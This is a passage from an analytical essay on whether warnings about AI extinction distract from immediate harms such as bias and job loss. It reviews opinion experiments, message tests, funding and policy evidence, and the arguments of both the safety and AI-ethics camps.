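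The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, with agreement slipping from 3.21 to 3.07. Before reading, participants considered mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, but afterwards they considered stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. This change helps explain why agreement fell even after people read about runaway AI. Agreement fell further among people who had read the neutral packets, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. Relative to them, the Doomsday readers ended up more worried about losing control, though Hou and colleagues didn't test that comparison.

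The questions on AI replacing human workers come closest to an immediate harm. Unlike a P value, a Bayes factor can favor the absence of an effect, and for the average of the six questions it favored no shift by 7 to 1. That seems better evidence of no distraction than a P value of 0.45, but the average combines questions about whether AI will match doctors and teachers, whether people would want it to take over from them, and whether human experts will lose their jobs. The Doomsday readers leaned towards expecting experts to be replaced and away from wanting an AI doctor. Neither change was conclusive, and averaging them partly cancels them out. None of the questions asked whether job losses or bias had come to seem less important, so the experiment shows that reading can make people view AI more negatively but doesn't test whether it distracts them from immediate harms.

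Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, made people choose between messages about AI, which ratings don't require. The four work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand rules that reduce AI risks, including extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out what would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

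Jobs and children came first overall, and existential risk came last, though it placed fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues add that online searches for "AI extinction" have remained extremely low despite the prominent warnings since 2023.

Some theme has to finish last with this method, so a low score doesn't mean that a message has no appeal. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also lower a theme's score a lot. A single unpopular message lowered the score for mental health. The study also didn't measure whether reading about extinction made the messages about jobs less appealing. The result does weaken one premise of the distraction argument in *Noema*, that extinction attracts an unusual share of attention, because it attracted the least when these respondents had to choose.

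## Does the claim hold for policy, funding and advocacy?

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-writer of the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, used to make the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he praised it and admitted that he had been wrong, though he had already changed his mind more than a year earlier.

Narayanan distinguishes distraction in individual opinion, which the experiments tested, from distraction among the coalitions of advocates that influence policy. One could happen without the other. For example, voters might worry about biased hiring software as much as ever while the officials drafting a law hear only from people worried about extinction. But Narayanan doesn't think the coalitions have been distracted either. He thinks the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since 2023, though they are generally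 unwilling to work together.

He gives the example of the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, ending both sets of provisions. The order is still evidence about 2023, because it addressed immediate harms even though worry about extinction was at its height in Washington. It is impossible to know whether an order written without that worry would have given those harms more space.

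### Grunewald's evidence from 2023

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety camp, complained that people kept asserting or denying that existential risk distracts from immediate harms without checking. He then examined the claim using policy, Google searches, Twitter follower counts, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. His data cover only the first months after existential risk became big news.

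His main evidence on policy was the executive order, which Joy Buolamwini had called "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference, although bills are easy to introduce.

At the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence that existential risk crowds out other concerns, but gave it less weight than the contrary evidence from the executive order. He reasoned that an international summit has good reason to concentrate on global dangers, and that the organizers had said other national and international processes were better suited to bias and misinformation.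 The second reason is weak if those processes don't adequately address these harms.

Grunewald estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics, allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they typically varied), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3 and searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4. The only other estimate distinguishable from zero was a fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics", which is in his table but not in his discussion.

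These are effects only if nothing else was driving both kinds of search, and Grunewald says his model is inaccurate. It also implied that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher. Searches for copyright are also a poor test, since most people who look it up aren't thinking about AI.

People who work on immediate harms gained followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage. Meredith Whittaker and Bender had some of the most sudden gains. Both were prominent opponents of extinction talk, so some of their new followers may have been drawn by the dispute.

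The grants are stronger evidence. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its five-year grant of 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Grunewald warned that foundations take months to decide and may take longer to change their priorities, so these figures are evidence against an immediate collapse in funding but not against a slow decline.

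One argument for the safety side draws on environmentalism, saying that nobody accuses people who worry about climate catastrophe of distracting from habitat loss. Grunewald wasn't convinced. He thought that very few environmentalists care only about present damage, and that those few do complain about the distraction. Perhaps more people should make that complaint, given that air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide.

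He considered each of these strands of evidence weak by itself, but together they gave him some reason to think that immediate harms had not lost attention or money so far.

### Newer figures

Nobody appears to have repeated Grunewald's exercise, and the newer figures are scattered. The largest is in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one argument for existential risk. It reports that the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, received over $600 million in 2024. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, actually gave the money in 2021, before the warnings that critics blame for the distraction, and the press reported it in 2024. The sum is about three times what the ten philanthropies promised, but there is no sign that Buterin would otherwise have spent it on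 algorithmic bias.

Immediate harms get little space in American federal policy. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 documents and found that 597, or 87.3 percent, do not cover unfair discrimination at all, and only 37 cover it well. Attention to extinction might have displaced these harms, but so might attention to military procurement or competition with China. To find out whether existential risk displaced them, someone would have to measure its coverage in the same way and track both over time.

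Existential risk has gained ground in the British Parliament. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that demands controls to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, according to UnHerd (2026). The balance seems different in Africa, where *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) describes long-term structural risks, such as the concentration of AI power, as less visible in policy debate than election disinformation or job losses. Those structural risks aren't extinction risks, but the example suggests that a country's AI agenda doesn't automatically shift towards long-term concerns.

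### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Most critics made the distraction claim in opinion pieces and interviews. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned it into a formal argument so that they could examine its parts:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation;
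   - it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
   - it leads politicians to aim legislation at AI that may exist in the future.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

The argument's conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. This follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues dispute the premises. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

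Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since its success could have produced both the investment and the fear of existential risk. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

Executives are prominent too, but academics and civil society figures signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside them. Swoboda and colleagues think the executives owe their influence to their existing power and resources. They add that powerful industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products.

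They found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. Companies respond to present harms that threaten their brands. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, for example, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They concede that a company could cause some distraction by talking abstractly about future systems while playing down current problems.

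In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that smaller, specialized models could be just as disruptive.

The second premise holds only if attention to one danger takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased and toxic text out of a training dataset might help with current harms but do nothing about extinction. They conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

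They show that critics have not proved their case, but not that the critics are wrong. Much of the evidence they cite that immediate harms kept their share of attention comes from Grunewald, so it doesn't independently confirm his findings. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute.

Later events have also weakened their doubts about corporate framing. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes existential risk seriously, wrote that AI companies' warnings had intensified and now included calls to slow AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, denies that this is a ploy, partly because the same executives were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies. That is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't address distraction, because a warning takes up the same amount of news coverage whether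 or not it is sincere.

### How institutions could shift while opinion does not

Critics could be right about distraction even if the public stays just as worried about immediate harms. If people focused on extinction take more of the sessions at a summit, or more of the seats on an advisory committee, work on bias or surveillance could suffer.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, made an early version of this case in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation and overdependence on AI. They argue that the UK summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI instead prioritized speculative catastrophes. They call the difference a "visibility gap", and point out that the communities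 AI harms most are also underrepresented in government decisions about it.

Their review documents what researchers were writing about but didn't measure what governments were discussing, so the government side of the gap rests on their reading of a few prominent events. The UK summit is a fair example, as Grunewald had admitted, but one summit can't show what happened to regulation as a whole.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, add examples from Europe and the United States. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about "risk of extinction" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who warns of existential risk, to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft,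 would have required safety testing and made companies legally liable. Bareis and colleagues then make the same argument about limited attention as the *Noema* essay.

The examples show that people worried about extinction have gained influence, but not that anyone else has lost it. Bengio's appointment would count as displacement if the working group had then neglected harms such as discrimination, but Bareis and colleagues don't examine the group's work. The 81 academic papers they reviewed are about existential risk, not policy. Bareis and colleagues also credit Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen with moving existential risk to the center of American policymaking. That is hard to believe of Andreessen, who has publicly insisted that AI will not destroy the world.

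Their point about influence looks stronger on the question of who counts as an expert. In an October 2026 article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects that the AI industry has set the terms of debate and that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best. He describes a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." The presenter might have had more questions if a sociologist or a labor lawyer had been in the studio. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not detect this effect, because it concerns who gets to speak rather than how an audience reacts.

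Similar complaints multiplied in the autumn of 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reports the same worry from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI’s existential crisis*, argue instead that if companies warn that their own technology could be catastrophic, the public that funds it should ask for more than promises of economic growth. One can agree with that and still reject the distraction claim. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch also wants more attention to accountability, but Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability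 for AI*, say that it takes long-term risks seriously.

Funding and policy influence could differ between two fields even when both receive similar attention. In a related dispute, *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares work on robot rights with work on algorithmic harm. It finds similar numbers of publications but substantial differences in funding and in how far the ideas reach policy. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove one field displaced the other, and the argument that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms lacks the same proof.

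*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* considers Hoes and Gilardi's experiments alongside the visibility gap and treats the question of whether institutions are distracted as still contested. That seems right, because the critics have a plausible account of how institutions could become distracted and some evidence of unequal influence, but they haven't shown that protections against immediate harms weakened as a result.

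### Do immediate harms crowd out existential risk?

Some people in the safety camp have the opposite complaint. In his response to Narayanan, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that ethics concerns were "poisoning the well" for existential risk. By his account, the Trump administration and many people in Congress associated the word "safety" with the ethics camp's politics and had stopped listening, although they would engage with extinction once someone could explain it to them. He offered this as an observation from Washington in 2025, without data. He also thinks most measures against one kind of harm are neutral or helpful for the other, except when both draw on the same limited budget.

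Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an older fear that taking up everyday concerns would keep existential risk out of legislation. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would turn AI safety into an "omnicause" that tries to address everybody's grievances. Bills on child safety or data centers can attract popular support, and lawmakers might pass those and drop provisions on extinction.

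Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever organized groups take part will shape the result. Advocates can't easily organize people around existential risk alone. Transformer reports that the issue came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll, and that a San Francisco march against the AI race in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, therefore wants to take "side roads" through worries about children and data centers.

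Leicht and the critics both assume that a law or a campaign has room for only one kind of danger, and each fears it will be the one the other side emphasizes. Both could be right in different places, since an international summit may focus on global catastrophe while a member of Congress focuses on whatever voters mention at town halls. But if Narayanan is right that the camps benefit from each other, both sides are exaggerating the conflict.

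### Group status and the size of the risks

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suspects that the dispute isn't really about scarce attention. He points out that nobody says talking about police incompetence distracts from police corruption, even though newspapers have limited space for both. The same people tend to complain about both problems, so a victory on one helps them with the other.

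In AI, the best-known people on each side often oppose each other. Byrnes suggests that endorsing action against extinction implicitly concedes that its advocates, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been right and that critics such as Timnit Gebru had been wrong. In his account, this shifts respect from the critics to the advocates, along with some credibility on every other subject. He doesn't think anyone reasons this way deliberately, and he offers no direct evidence that they do so unconsciously.

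One reader objected that the police comparison assumes both problems are real. To a skeptic, talk of extinction sounds more like a claim that demons are possessing the police, and a reformer who wants to discuss corruption has good reason to call that a distraction. Byrnes replied that people usually treat odd beliefs more gently when they come from allies. For example, a climate scientist might say that environmentalists who believe in a living Earth are right about deforestation, without commenting on that belief.

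He may be right about the hostility, but status is part of the institutional problem. Governments choose advisers partly by reputation, so a group that loses standing may also lose its seats on advisory committees. The critics could be both defending their status and raising a legitimate worry about policy.

The reader's objection leads back to Grunewald, who concluded after collecting his evidence that distraction wasn't an important subject. He thought people should argue about how likely and how serious each danger is, because agreeing on that would settle most of the dispute. In his view, a minuscule risk of extinction would deserve no place in policy debates even if discussing it didn't draw attention away from anything else.

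AI researchers are far from agreeing on how large the existential risk is. In a 2024 survey that Alexander cites, over half of 1,580 AI researchers put the chance of extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 percent or more. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not show which researchers were right.
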